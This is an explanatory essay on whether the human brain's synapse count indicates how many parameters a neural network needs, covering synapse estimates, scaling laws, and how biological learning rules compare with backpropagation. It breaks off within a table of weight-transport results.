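# Can the size of a brain tell us how large a neural network must be? Differences in learning rules and hardware

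## What would have to be true for a brain's size to tell us a network's size?

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and somewhere between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the connections between them. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, has a similar-looking layout, with many simple units and a number on each connection that training adjusts. These numbers are called parameters, or weights. Synapses also change strength as an animal learns, so people often compare the two counts and infer from the number of synapses how large a network must be to match the brain.

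An estimate of a network's size based on a brain's size could be off by a lot in either direction. Brains appear to learn by different rules than artificial networks, their parts are noisy, their neurons communicate in pulses, and each brain learns from a single lifetime of experience. Any of these differences could make one synapse worth more or less than one parameter.

### Synapses and parameters

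A typical neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them along a long fibre called the axon. When the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief pulse that runs down the axon to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the activity of the two cells. Carlsmith (2020), a philosopher by training who consulted more than thirty experts, sets out this simple picture in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He also lists what it omits, including chemicals that spread beyond the synapse, direct electrical contacts between cells, and possible signalling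 by glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

An artificial unit is much simpler than a neuron. It multiplies each input by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Inputs of 2 and 3 with weights of 0.5 and 1 give 1 + 3 = 4. If the second weight were −1, the total would be −2 and the unit would output zero. Researchers usually compare a unit's output to a neuron's firing rate, and its weights to synaptic weights. These similarities are real but loose, and they don't guarantee that one unit is equivalent to one neuron or one weight to one synapse.

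### How many synapses there are

The neuron count is the firmer of the two numbers, though it has been questioned. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities, gives 86.1 billion, plus or minus 8.1 billion, from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues. Goriely (2024) asked whether anyone really knows the number in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. Lent (2025), who helped produce the figure, defended it in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* against complaints about sample size and method.

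Nobody has counted the synapses of a whole human brain. The best direct estimates cover the neocortex, the folded outer sheet. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) used an electron microscope to measure the density of synapses in small blocks of tissue from five young men's brains, then multiplied by volume. The average was 164 trillion, with a spread between brains of about 17%. A 2003 review, *Aging and the human neocortex*, put the total at roughly 150 trillion.

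A newer and quite different measurement allows a rough check. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) reports about 150 million synapses in about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. The fragment holds about 16,000 neurons, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. That is about 9,400 synapses per neuron. The 2009 count puts about 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 0.7 billion in the brainstem and other deep structures, which leaves about 16 billion for the cortex. At 9,400 synapses per neuron, the cortex would have about 150 trillion synapses.

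That agreement is partly luck. The fragment came from one place in one person's brain, and cortical models assume different densities. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, more than four times the fragment's density. Other estimates of the cortex's total range from 60 trillion synapses, an older textbook value recorded in AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, to 360 trillion in BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex*. The BioNumbers entry carries a warning that its figure of 29,800 synapses per neuron does not appear in the source cited for it.

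Estimates of the brain's total synapse count mostly come from multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron. The usual textbook range of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, times 100 billion neurons, gives 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith adopts that range. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects published values of 30 to 138 billion neurons and 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron to estimate how much storage a complete map would take. Nowinski halves the product because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice, which gives a range of 15 trillion to about 2,000 trillion synapses.

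The brain probably has between a hundred trillion and a few hundred trillion synapses. The lowest estimate, fifteen trillion, isn't believable because it is a tenth of what the cortex alone seems to hold. The highest estimates aren't believable either, because they assume that every neuron has as many synapses as a cortical neuron, when 80% of neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are tiny cells with only a handful of inputs. The round figure in the popular press, for example in Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025), is 100 trillion, which is probably a little low. An error of two or three times hardly matters here, because we know far less about how many parameters correspond to one synapse than about how many synapses there are.

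### What "scale" means for a network

A network gets its weights through training, which usually starts from random values. The program runs an example through the network, and a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the wanted one. An algorithm called backpropagation, which the next section explains, then calculates each weight's slope, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent uses these slopes to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a weight's slope is +3 and the step size is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.03. The program repeats this over a very large number of examples, and the weights gradually move towards values that work.

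The scale of a neural network can mean its number of parameters, its training compute or its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. Training data is the amount of text, images or experience that the network learns from. A network can rank very differently on these three measures. Carlsmith notes that ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, learned from about five million games against itself, far more than any person could play.

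Synapses correspond roughly to a network's parameters, a lifetime of neural activity to its training compute, and a lifetime of experience to its training data. Anatomists can come closest to measuring the synapse count. By comparison, Carlsmith's range for the brain's operations per second spans a factor of ten thousand, and it concerns running a system of human ability, not training one.

A scaling law ties one of these quantities to performance. Researchers train a series of networks of different sizes, measure the error of each, and fit a curve. The usual form is

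error = a × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters (or the compute, or the data), a is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent. Often the error here is only the part above some floor that no amount of scale removes.

With an exponent of 0.1, chosen for illustration, ten times as many parameters multiply the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, so an error of 10% becomes 7.9%. Halving the error takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as many parameters. With an exponent of 0.2, it takes only 2^5, or 32, times as many. A small difference in the exponent therefore makes a large difference in the size needed for a given level of performance.

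The scaling hypothesis is that much of the progress toward general intelligence will come from training fairly simple, general-purpose networks with more parameters, compute and data, and that broader abilities will appear without a new invention for each. Brains come into that debate partly because the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain. In the 2009 count, its numbers of cells were about what one would expect for a primate of human proportions.

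### Four claims that people draw from brains

"The brain has a hundred trillion synapses" can serve as a premise for at least four conclusions, and they differ greatly in strength.

The weakest claim is one of possibility, that a physical system the size of a brain can be generally intelligent. The existence of humans establishes this, provided that machines could in principle do what brains do. The claim doesn't depend on how synapses compare with parameters, but it offers little guidance for choosing a network's size.

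*Sufficiency* is the further claim that this much scale is enough for some algorithm. If a modest number of parameters and operations could reproduce everything a synapse does, then a machine with a brain's worth of them could perform as a brain does, given the right program. Carlsmith's study is about this kind of claim for computing power, and he says repeatedly that the right program may be very hard to create. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* illustrates the difficulty. It has 302 neurons and around 7,000 connections, and biologists have had the wiring map since 1986. Yet as of 2020, Carlsmith reports, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions, and lack of scale was plainly not the reason.

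*Necessity* is the claim that nothing smaller would work. It does not follow from sufficiency, as Carlsmith illustrates with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge and know of only one like it, made of bricks. By counting its bricks, you learn that, say, 100,000 are enough, but you don't learn the minimum, because the old bridge may use more than it needs.

Brains may not be wasteful, though. The brain uses around a fifth of a resting body's energy, so natural selection ought to have trimmed any large surplus. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised on Carlsmith's study, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. If so, the brain's size would be some evidence of the minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea. One weakness is that evolution was limited to living cells and the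 learning rules they can carry out, and the most efficient design under those constraints need not be the most efficient on a chip.

Arguments about AI usually rely on the claim of *equal size*, that a network trained by gradient descent needs about as many parameters as the brain has synapses. People use it to argue that networks are still too small, or that they will soon be large enough. But the brain is not an example of a network trained by gradient descent. In Carlsmith's bridge analogy, if the old bridge is steel, we cannot say how many bricks are "equivalent" to it until we know what the bricks must achieve and how the builder will lay them. Carlsmith also separates the computing power that suffices in principle from the computing power that suffices for a system that real training and engineering could find. Equal size is a claim of the second kind, so it needs evidence about training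 as well as brains.

### The conversion factor

Let the conversion factor k be the number of parameters in a gradient-trained network that do the work of one synapse. The network that matches a brain with S synapses has k × S parameters, so the two are about the same size only if k is close to 1. If S is 10^14, the matching network has 100 trillion parameters when k is 1, one trillion when k is 0.01, and 1,000 trillion when k is 10. Biological measurements give us S but almost no direct information about k.

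Scaling laws show how a modest difference between the two systems could move k far from one. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the brain's learning method leaves an error 10% higher than gradient descent would at the same size. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, the brain needs 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as many connections to reach the same error, so k is about 0.4.

If the exponents differed instead, at 0.08 for the brain's method and 0.1 for gradient descent, with the same constant a for both, a brain with 10^10 synapses would match a network of 10^8 parameters, and k would be 0.01. A brain with 10^14 synapses would match a network of about 1.6 × 10^11 parameters, and k would be 0.0016. No single conversion factor would exist because k would change with size, and a value measured on small systems would be wrong for a human brain.

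The factor can also differ for parameters, compute and data. Many image networks apply one small patch of weights at every position in a picture. A patch of 100 weights at 10,000 positions means 100 parameters and a million multiplications. As far as anyone knows, a brain cannot copy a weight from one synapse to another, so it would need a million separate synapses to do the same job in one pass. The network would have ten thousand times fewer parameters than the brain tissue has synapses, but both would perform the same number of operations. The network might still need far more pictures to learn from than an animal ever sees. Showing that networks need fewer parameters than brains have synapses therefore does not show that they need less compute or data to train, or vice versa.

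Several differences affect k: the learning rule, noise and low precision, spikes, the reuse of connections over time, learning from one continuous stream, and the amount of experience. If they acted independently, their effects would multiply. Three differences that each cut k to a third would together cut it to a twenty-seventh, while one that tripled k would cancel one that cut it to a third. They probably do not act independently, since a noisy synapse, for example, may also be harder to train. The following sections estimate how much each difference raises or lowers k, starting with the learning rule.

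## How do synapses learn, and could they be doing something like backpropagation?

If synapses learn in nearly the way backpropagation does, the learning rule gives little reason to expect the conversion factor k to be far from 1. A much cruder rule would make k smaller. Neuroscientists have found several ways synapses change, but they don't know how those changes together produce a learned skill.

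### Backpropagation in a chain of three neurons

Suppose three artificial neurons, A, B and C, are connected in a row, with a weight of 0.5 from A to B and a weight of 3 from B to C. In this example, each neuron's activity is just its input times the weight, without the fixed function that usually follows the multiplication. If A's activity is 2, then B's is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and C's is 1 × 3 = 3. If the right answer is 5, the output is 2 too low.

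Researchers call the problem of working out how much each connection contributed to such an error *credit assignment*. Backpropagation solves it by calculating an error term for each neuron, which measures how strongly a rise in that neuron's activity would reduce the loss (here, half the square of the shortfall). C's error term is the shortfall itself, 2. B affects the output only through the weight of 3, so B's error term is 3 × 2 = 6. Each weight then changes by this amount:

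change = step size × sender's activity × receiver's error term

With a step size of 0.01, the weight from A to B rises by 0.01 × 2 × 6 = 0.12, to 0.62. The weight from B to C rises by 0.01 × 1 × 2 = 0.02, to 3.02. When A's activity is 2 again, B's is 1.24 and C's is about 3.74, so the shortfall has dropped from 2 to about 1.26.

In a larger network, where a neuron feeds many others, its error term is the sum of their error terms, each multiplied by the weight of the connection, times the slope of the neuron's own function (Whittington and Bogacz, *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, 2019). Suppose A also feeds a neuron D, which connects to C through a weight of −1. When the output is 2 too low, D's error term is −1 × 2 = −2. So to correct the same mistake, B should become more active and D less active.

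### What backpropagation would require of a brain

The weight of 3 is used twice, to calculate C's activity and B's error term. A computer reads the same stored number both times. A synapse carries its main signal in one direction, so a brain would need a separate connection from C back to B and would have to keep the two equally strong as they changed. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Whittington and Bogacz note that cortical neurons connect in both directions far more often than expected by chance, but not always, and the two connections in a pair would still have to end up equally strong.

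Backpropagation also runs in two phases. The program first computes an answer, then stops and works backwards. To change the weight from A to B, it needs A's activity from the forward phase, so it stores that number. An animal keeps seeing and moving while it learns, so A's activity may have changed a lot by the time feedback arrives. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model of cortical circuits that learns without separate phases or stored activity.

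The error terms pose another problem. B needs +6 and D needs −2, so each neuron needs its own signal, which may be negative, but neurons cannot fire at a rate below zero. Neurons also already use their firing to pass on activity. Feedback in a living brain alters that activity, whereas the error terms in an ordinary network do not. Whittington and Bogacz treat the lack of any obvious place for error terms as historically a major objection to backpropagation in the brain.

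### The rules neuroscientists have found

A computer can calculate how much to change a connection's weight from the activities and weights of many neurons, including neurons that the connection does not touch. *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* points out that a brain has no outside program to do this calculation. Synapses instead seem to follow *local* learning rules, which use only signals present at the synapse. According to *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, the literature suggests that these signals are the sender's activity, the receiver's activity, the synapse's current strength and a reward signal that reaches many synapses at once.

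The oldest such rule takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger:

change = step size × sender's activity × receiver's activity

In the chain, Hebbian learning raises the weight from A to B by 0.01 × 2 × 1 = 0.02 and the weight from B to C by 0.01 × 1 × 3 = 0.03. It would make the same changes if the right answer were 1 and the output were too high. Hebbian learning can store that two things occurred together, but on its own it cannot correct a mistake.

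Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, adds the order of events. A synapse strengthens if the receiver fires shortly after the sender and weakens if the receiver fires shortly before it. A standard formula, for a gap of t milliseconds, is

change = p × e^(−t/τ) if the receiver fires after the sender

change = −q × e^(−t/τ) if the receiver fires before the sender

where p and q set the largest possible changes and τ, the width of the window, is typically about 20 milliseconds. A gap of 10 milliseconds gives 61% of the largest change, a gap of 40 milliseconds gives 14%, and a gap of 100 milliseconds gives less than 1%. Not every synapse follows this version. Whittington and Bogacz describe another, probably present at several types of synapse, in which near-coincident spikes strengthen the connection in either order and every spike from the sender weakens it slightly.

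Feedback on an animal's behaviour usually arrives long after a window of 20 milliseconds has closed. Three-factor rules bridge the gap with an *eligibility trace*, a temporary chemical mark that joint activity leaves at the synapse and that fades over time. The synapse changes only if a signal such as dopamine, which many dopamine neurons release when a reward is better than expected, arrives before the mark has gone:

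change = step size × eligibility trace × dopamine signal

If the trace fades with a time constant of one second, a reward that comes two seconds later still finds about 14% of it.

Dopamine reaches large groups of neurons, so B and D would get the same signal when they need opposite ones. A rule that uses this shared signal can still work if activity varies randomly and the trace records whether a neuron was more or less active than usual. Over many attempts, good results will coincide slightly more often with B being more active than usual than with it being less active. But each neuron's effect is hard to pick out when thousands of others vary at the same time. In an account from MIT, Mark Harnett, whose laboratory ran the mouse experiment described below, calls this kind of learning workable but inefficient. Whittington and Bogacz report that models relying on one global error signal learn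 slowly and get worse as networks grow.

A different rule operates in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. Some neurons there, called place cells, fire when the animal is in a particular spot. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* reviews how the connections between two hippocampal areas, CA3 and CA1, can strengthen after one event called a dendritic plateau, a long-lasting rise in voltage in the receiver's far dendrites. The sender's activity can be seconds away from the plateau, either before or after it, and no repetition is necessary. Neuroscientists call this behavioural-timescale plasticity. A simplified version of the formula that modellers use is

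change = g × (largest possible strength − current strength) − l × current strength

where g and l both depend on how much the trace left by the sender overlaps in time with the plateau. A large overlap favours g, which strengthens weak synapses, and a small one favours l, which weakens strong synapses. The plateau resembles a teaching signal, and it is more likely when an animal explores somewhere new. But it seems to mark a moment at which to learn, and nothing in the rule makes its size match an error.

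### How local rules could approximate a gradient

None of these formulas contains B's error term of 6. Theorists have looked for circuits that would produce something close to it using only local signals.

*Feedback alignment* sends the error back through fixed random weights instead of matching ones. Suppose the feedback weight from C to B is 1 instead of 3. B's error term is then 1 × 2 = 2, and the weight from A to B rises by 0.04 instead of 0.12. The change is still in the right direction, and the shortfall drops to about 1.74.

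If the random feedback weight is −1, the weight from A to B falls instead, and at first the output moves away from 5. After more updates, that weight drops below zero and B's activity becomes negative. The weight from B to C changes in proportion to B's activity, so it now falls too and eventually turns negative. The B-to-C weight then has the same sign as the feedback weight, and the updates push the output towards 5. With very small steps, the chain settles at weights of about −2.8 and −0.9, which give the right answer.

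*Brain-inspired Predictive Coding Improves the Performance of Machine Challenging Tasks* credits feedback alignment to Lillicrap and colleagues, and reports Liao and colleagues' finding that it matters whether the forward and backward weights have the same signs. That fits the example, where the wrong sign caused a long detour. Feedback alignment doesn't need exact copies of the forward weights, but it still needs a signed error signal that reaches each neuron without disturbing its activity.

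*Predictive coding* provides the signed error by adding neurons that represent it. Next to each ordinary neuron sits an error neuron, whose activity is the difference between the ordinary neuron's activity and what the layer below predicts for it. In the chain, learning goes like this:

1. The circuit holds A at 2 and C at the right answer, 5. B is free to change and starts at 1.
2. C's error is 5 − 3 × 1 = 2. B's error is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.
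3. C's error pushes B's activity up, through a feedback connection with a weight of 3. B's own error grows as B moves away from 1, and pulls it back.
4. The two balance when B reaches 1.6. C's error is now 5 − 3 × 1.6 = 0.2 and B's error is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6.
5. Each weight changes by the step size times the sender's activity times the receiver's error, so the weight from A to B rises by 0.01 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.012 and the weight from B to C by 0.01 × 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.0032.

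B's error is three times C's, the same ratio as backpropagation's 6 to 2, because the push and the pull balance only when B's error equals C's error times the weight between them. The updates differ from backpropagation's because the errors are a tenth as large and B's activity has moved. But each synapse's change depends only on the activities of the two neurons it joins.

The circuit still needs matching weights in both directions. If these start out equal, they stay equal, because both undergo the same change. The circuit also needs a one-to-one pairing of ordinary and error neurons, and Whittington and Bogacz say there is no evidence for this in the neocortex.

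*Equilibrium propagation* compares two states of the same network. The network first settles with its output free. Then a weak pull, of strength β, nudges the output towards the right answer and the network settles again. In networks with equal weights in both directions, the rule is

change = (step size / β) × (sender × receiver in the nudged state − sender × receiver in the free state)

The same idea works for other networks whose activity settles by reducing an overall quantity called energy, including predictive coding networks. In the chain, a nudge with β = 0.01 moves B from 1 to about 1.055. Dividing the errors by β gives 5.45 for B and 1.82 for C. With β = 0.001 the figures are 5.94 and 1.98, almost exactly those of backpropagation, but B moves by only 0.006. Real neurons are noisy, so a change small enough to give an accurate gradient would be hard to detect.

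In both schemes, feedback changes activity before any weight changes. Lillicrap and colleagues proposed in 2020, in a paper called *Backpropagation and the brain*, that cortex may learn in this general way. Feedback from higher areas shifts the activity of neurons lower down, and synapses learn from the difference:

change = step size × sender's activity × (receiver's activity after the feedback − receiver's activity before it)

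If feedback moves B from 1 to 1.6, the weight from A to B rises by 0.012, as in predictive coding. The difference between B's two values has a size and a sign, so no neuron has to fire at a negative rate. STDP might provide the rule. If the receiver's firing rate is rising when the sender spikes, more of the receiver's spikes come after the sender's than before, and the synapse strengthens on average. If the rate is falling, the synapse weakens. According to Whittington and Bogacz, however, the synapse must not learn from rises and falls unrelated to feedback, so the circuit needs a signal for when feedback is present. Brain rhythms might supply that signal.

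Another group of models keeps activity and error separate within a single cell. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have basal dendrites near the cell body and a long apical dendrite that reaches towards the brain's surface, where much of the feedback from higher areas arrives. In the dendritic error model, nearby inhibitory cells learn to predict this feedback and cancel it. The feedback they fail to cancel remains in the apical dendrite as the neuron's error term. The inhibitory cells ideally need training before the rest of the network learns, and the model gives them their own one-to-one connections.

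The models in Whittington and Bogacz's review get about 1.7% to 3% of images wrong when recognising handwritten digits, a small and easy task. Ordinary networks have similar error rates. Larger tasks are much harder for these models, as the next section explains.

These schemes also affect the comparison of sizes. A network's parameter count includes each weight once, since backpropagation uses the same weights in both directions. A brain with separate feedback connections would have extra synapses for the return path, and its synapse count would include them. With one feedback synapse for every forward one, k would fall to about a half, even if the brain learned exactly as well as backpropagation does. The true effect is probably smaller because feedback connections also do other work, such as helping an animal interpret what it sees.

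### Teaching signals in living animals

To test whether neurons receive individual error signals, an experimenter must know which neurons ought to change, and in ordinary behaviour nobody knows this. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) decided themselves which neurons should change. According to MIT, *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

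The experimenters held six mice still under a microscope and measured calcium, which rises when neurons are active, in the retrosplenial cortex. In each mouse they chose eight or ten pyramidal neurons and split them at random into two equal groups, P+ and P−. A computer subtracted the average activity of P− from that of P+ and used the result to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. If the mouse brought the pattern to horizontal within 28 seconds, it got a drop of sugar water. P+ activity therefore reduced the error, and P− activity increased it. Before training, the experimenters set the difficulty so that about half the attempts would succeed by chance.

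The mice improved over two weeks, mainly because their P− neurons became less active while their P+ neurons stayed about the same. The experimenters also compared calcium in each neuron's upper dendrite with calcium near its cell body. The two usually rose together, so the experimenters fitted a line relating them and checked whether each dendritic signal was larger or smaller than the line predicted.

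P+ dendrites had relatively larger signals when the error was shrinking than when it was growing. P− dendrites showed the opposite pattern, and the difference appeared in all six mice. If every neuron had received the same broadcast signal, both groups should have shifted in the same direction. When the experimenters used light to switch on inhibitory cells that quieten the upper dendrites, the opposite signals disappeared and the mice learned poorly.

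This is the best evidence so far that cortical neurons get individual teaching signals, but the signals were weak. A classifier that used the dendritic differences correctly predicted whether an attempt was about to succeed 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The signals also followed how fast the error was changing, while backpropagation uses the error itself. And the light reduced the neurons' overall activity. Francioni and colleagues partly dealt with this by recalibrating the task for activity with the light on, but the mice may still have learned less because their dendrites were not working normally. The researchers leave open whether the dendritic signals cause synapses to change or just help with the task at that moment.

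Work on movement raises the same question. Scheib et al. (2026) studied the uppermost dendrites of the same broad class of neuron, in layer 5 of the cortex. They found that errors during learning led to extra activity there, specifically when the animal corrected its movement. This activity could help the neuron learn, or it could be part of making the correction.

Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, measured synapses in mice as they learned over two weeks to press a lever after a tone for a water reward (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*). One sensor detected glutamate, the chemical that arrives at a synapse, and another measured calcium in the receiving neuron. Synapses on basal dendrites strengthened if they were active when the neuron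 fired, as Hebb's rule predicts. Synapses on apical dendrites strengthened if they were active together with their neighbours. When the experimenters suppressed the neurons' firing, strengthening diminished on the basal dendrites but continued on the apical dendrites.

The UC San Diego experiment identified the kinds of activity that accompany strengthening, but not whether each synapse changed in proportion to its contribution to the mouse's mistakes. Komiyama's claim in *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* that the result fundamentally changes how we understand credit assignment therefore seems too strong. The experiment does show that one learning rule for the whole neuron is too simple, at least for the motor cortex neurons it examined. Cichon and Gan (2015), in *Branch-specific dendritic Ca2+ spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity*, had already found that different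 movement tasks set off calcium spikes on different branches of the same neuron, and that these spikes lastingly strengthened synapses active at the time.

The cerebellum has a better-known error signal, which matters for comparing sizes because most of the brain's neurons are there. Its large output neurons, Purkinje cells, each usually receive one powerful input, a climbing fibre, which tends to fire after a mistake. In the standard account, weaker inputs that are active at about the same time lose strength. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* discusses a rival rule from Bouvier and colleagues, in which inputs weaken only if a random disturbance of the climbing fibre is followed by an error signal. Data from eye-movement experiments do not support the rival rule so far. Under either rule, the error signal goes to the cells next to the output, and the cerebellum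 does not obviously need to pass it back through many layers.

Behaviour provides more indirect evidence. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024), Song, Millidge and colleagues argue that the shift in activity during predictive coding is useful in itself. In the chain, B moved to 1.6 before any weight changed, and 1.6 is close to the activity that would produce the right answer. They call this *prospective configuration*. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing because its ear is injured. Backpropagation weakens the shared connections behind both expectations, so the bear also expects less salmon next time. With prospective configuration, the network's activity first settles into a state that fits both the silence and the smell. The fall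 in shared activity creates an error at the smell output, and the network strengthens the connection to that output to compensate.

They then checked which method reproduces existing data. In one experiment, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it one way on a blue background and the other way on a red one. Later the experimenters applied the blue background's force on the red background. This changed how people then moved on the blue background, even though they had just seen only the red one. A small network using prospective configuration made the same adjustment, because the force reactivated a hidden neuron associated with blue. A network using backpropagation didn't, because that neuron stayed inactive and the weights leading from it could not change.

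Song and colleagues simulated small networks and ran no new animal experiments. They built the networks to include the hidden neurons that the explanation needs, although they report that more general networks behave the same way. Other learning methods might also fit the data. In several tests, their networks learned faster than networks trained with backpropagation, especially when the weights changed after every example, as they presumably do in an animal. This is a reason not to assume that the brain's method must be worse than backpropagation. If it were better at learning from one example at a time, k could rise above one for that kind of learning.

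### What the experiments leave undecided

Francioni and colleagues measured error signals and Wright and colleagues measured synapses, but neither group measured both. To show that a brain follows something like a gradient, researchers would have to measure both in the same experiment and find that the change in a synapse depends on the sending neuron's activity and on the error signal in the receiving neuron.

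The mouse experiment also tested only shallow credit assignment. The chosen neurons moved the pattern on the screen directly, so they were more like C in the chain than B. Backpropagation is most useful for neurons many connections away from the output, and Francioni and colleagues say further work must test whether error signals pass from layer to layer or arise separately in each layer. Errors caused by something a neuron did seconds earlier are even harder to trace, and they come up again with recurrence.

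Different brain regions may also learn in different ways. Hippocampal synapses can change after one event, cerebellar synapses seem to depend on a dedicated error input, and cortical synapses follow at least two learning rules within the same cell. A single conversion factor for the whole brain's learning might therefore average over systems with quite different values of k.

Even if experiments clearly showed that cortex approximates a gradient, the number of synapses it needs would remain unknown, because that depends on how good the approximation is. An update that points only roughly in the right direction can still reduce the error, but the network may need more connections to reduce it as much. Animal experiments so far have not measured this accuracy, and *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* notes that neuroscientists cannot yet record large numbers of synapses directly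 as they change. For now, any estimate of how the learning rule affects k has to come from training artificial networks of different sizes with these rules and comparing their errors.

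## How far do brain-like learning rules fall behind as networks grow?

Several learning rules that a brain could plausibly use work about as well as backpropagation in small networks. To estimate k, we need to know whether this is still true in large ones. For the crudest rules, which work by trial and error, theorists can calculate the answer.

### What trial and error costs

Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, analysed a network whose N inputs connect directly to M outputs, with no layers in between. Each output is the weighted sum of the inputs, so there are M × N weights. The network sees random inputs one at a time and has to learn to give the same answers as another network whose weights stay fixed. They compared three methods:

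- Gradient descent calculates every weight's slope exactly.
- Node perturbation adds a small random amount to each output and checks whether the total error went up or down. If it went down, the weights change so that each output moves further in the direction of its random amount. If it went up, they change the opposite way.
- Weight perturbation does the same, but adds a random amount to every weight instead of every output.

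The formula for node perturbation is

change = −(step size / σ²) × change in total error × random amount at the output × sender's activity

where σ² is the variance of the random amounts. Every output receives the same number, the change in total error, much as many neurons receive the same dopamine signal. The average change is the same as gradient descent's, but the more outputs vary at once, the more examples it takes for each one's true effect to show.

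When each method uses the step size that makes it learn fastest, the error shrinks by a roughly constant fraction per example. In large networks that fraction is about 1/N for gradient descent, 1/(M × N) for node perturbation and 1/(M × N²) for weight perturbation. With 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the numbers are:

| Method | Fall in error per example | Examples to halve the error | Time at one example per second |
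|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 part in 1,000 | about 690 | 12 minutes |
| Node perturbation | 1 part in 100,000 | about 69,000 | 19 hours |
| Weight perturbation | 1 part in 100 million | about 69 million | 2.2 years |

So node perturbation is slower than gradient descent by a factor of the number of outputs, and weight perturbation is slower than node perturbation by a factor of the number of inputs. The 2005 journal version gives the same two factors but adds that they depend on the inputs and the task. If the inputs vary mostly along a few directions, the problem is effectively smaller and trial and error does better. With only a few outputs, node perturbation can learn almost as fast as gradient descent. All three methods learn at the same rate if they share a small enough step size, but only because that step size makes gradient descent much slower than it could be.

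Werfel and colleagues also tried a network with a middle layer and ten units in each layer. All three methods learned equally well with a step size of 0.0004. At 0.004, weight perturbation no longer reached a low error, and at 0.04 node perturbation failed too.

In a brain, neurons far from the output would have to vary as well, and the slowdown grows with the number of things that vary. If all of the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons varied independently and learned from one reward signal, the slowdown would be in the billions by the formula, and an 80-year life lasts only about 2.5 billion seconds. Varying the neurons in turn would not help, because each would have to wait for the others. Unless most tasks depend on only a few directions of change, the cortex must have more specific teaching signals. This fits the opposite signals that Francioni and colleagues saw in the dendrites of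 their mice.

This slowdown is measured in training examples, and all three methods train the same 100,000 weights. It raises the number of synapses a brain needs only indirectly. If the brain runs out of experience before it has finished learning, extra synapses might make up for part of the shortfall.

### Random feedback on a harder task

Feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights, avoids most of this problem by giving each neuron its own error signal. It learns simple tasks as well as backpropagation does, but does much worse on harder ones. Al Mubasher and Awad's survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that Bartunov and colleagues tested it in 2018 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that a network has to sort into 1,000 categories. Feedback alignment was right about a quarter as often as backpropagation. Target propagation, which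 sends each layer a target for its activity instead of an error, failed on ImageNet. The gap between these methods and backpropagation was largest in deep networks and in convolutional networks, which reuse one patch of weights across an image.

*Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) compares five ways of sending errors back through two networks from the same family, ResNet-18 with about 12 million weights and ResNet-50 with about 26 million. The table gives the percentage of test pictures each network got wrong. Guessing would get 99.9% wrong.

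| How errors travel back | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 30.1 | 22.9 |
| Weight Mirror | 30.2 | 23.4 |
| Kolen-Pollack | 29.2 | 23.9 |
| Sign-symmetry (right signs, wrong sizes) | 39.2 | 33.8 |
| Feedback alignment | 97.4 | 98.9 |

The larger network made fewer mistakes with every method except feedback alignment, which was barely better than guessing at either size. To see why, Akrout and colleagues measured the angle between each layer's error signals and the ones backpropagation would have sent, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means the two are unrelated. The angle stayed above 80° in most layers with feedback alignment and below 25° in all layers with Weight Mirror.

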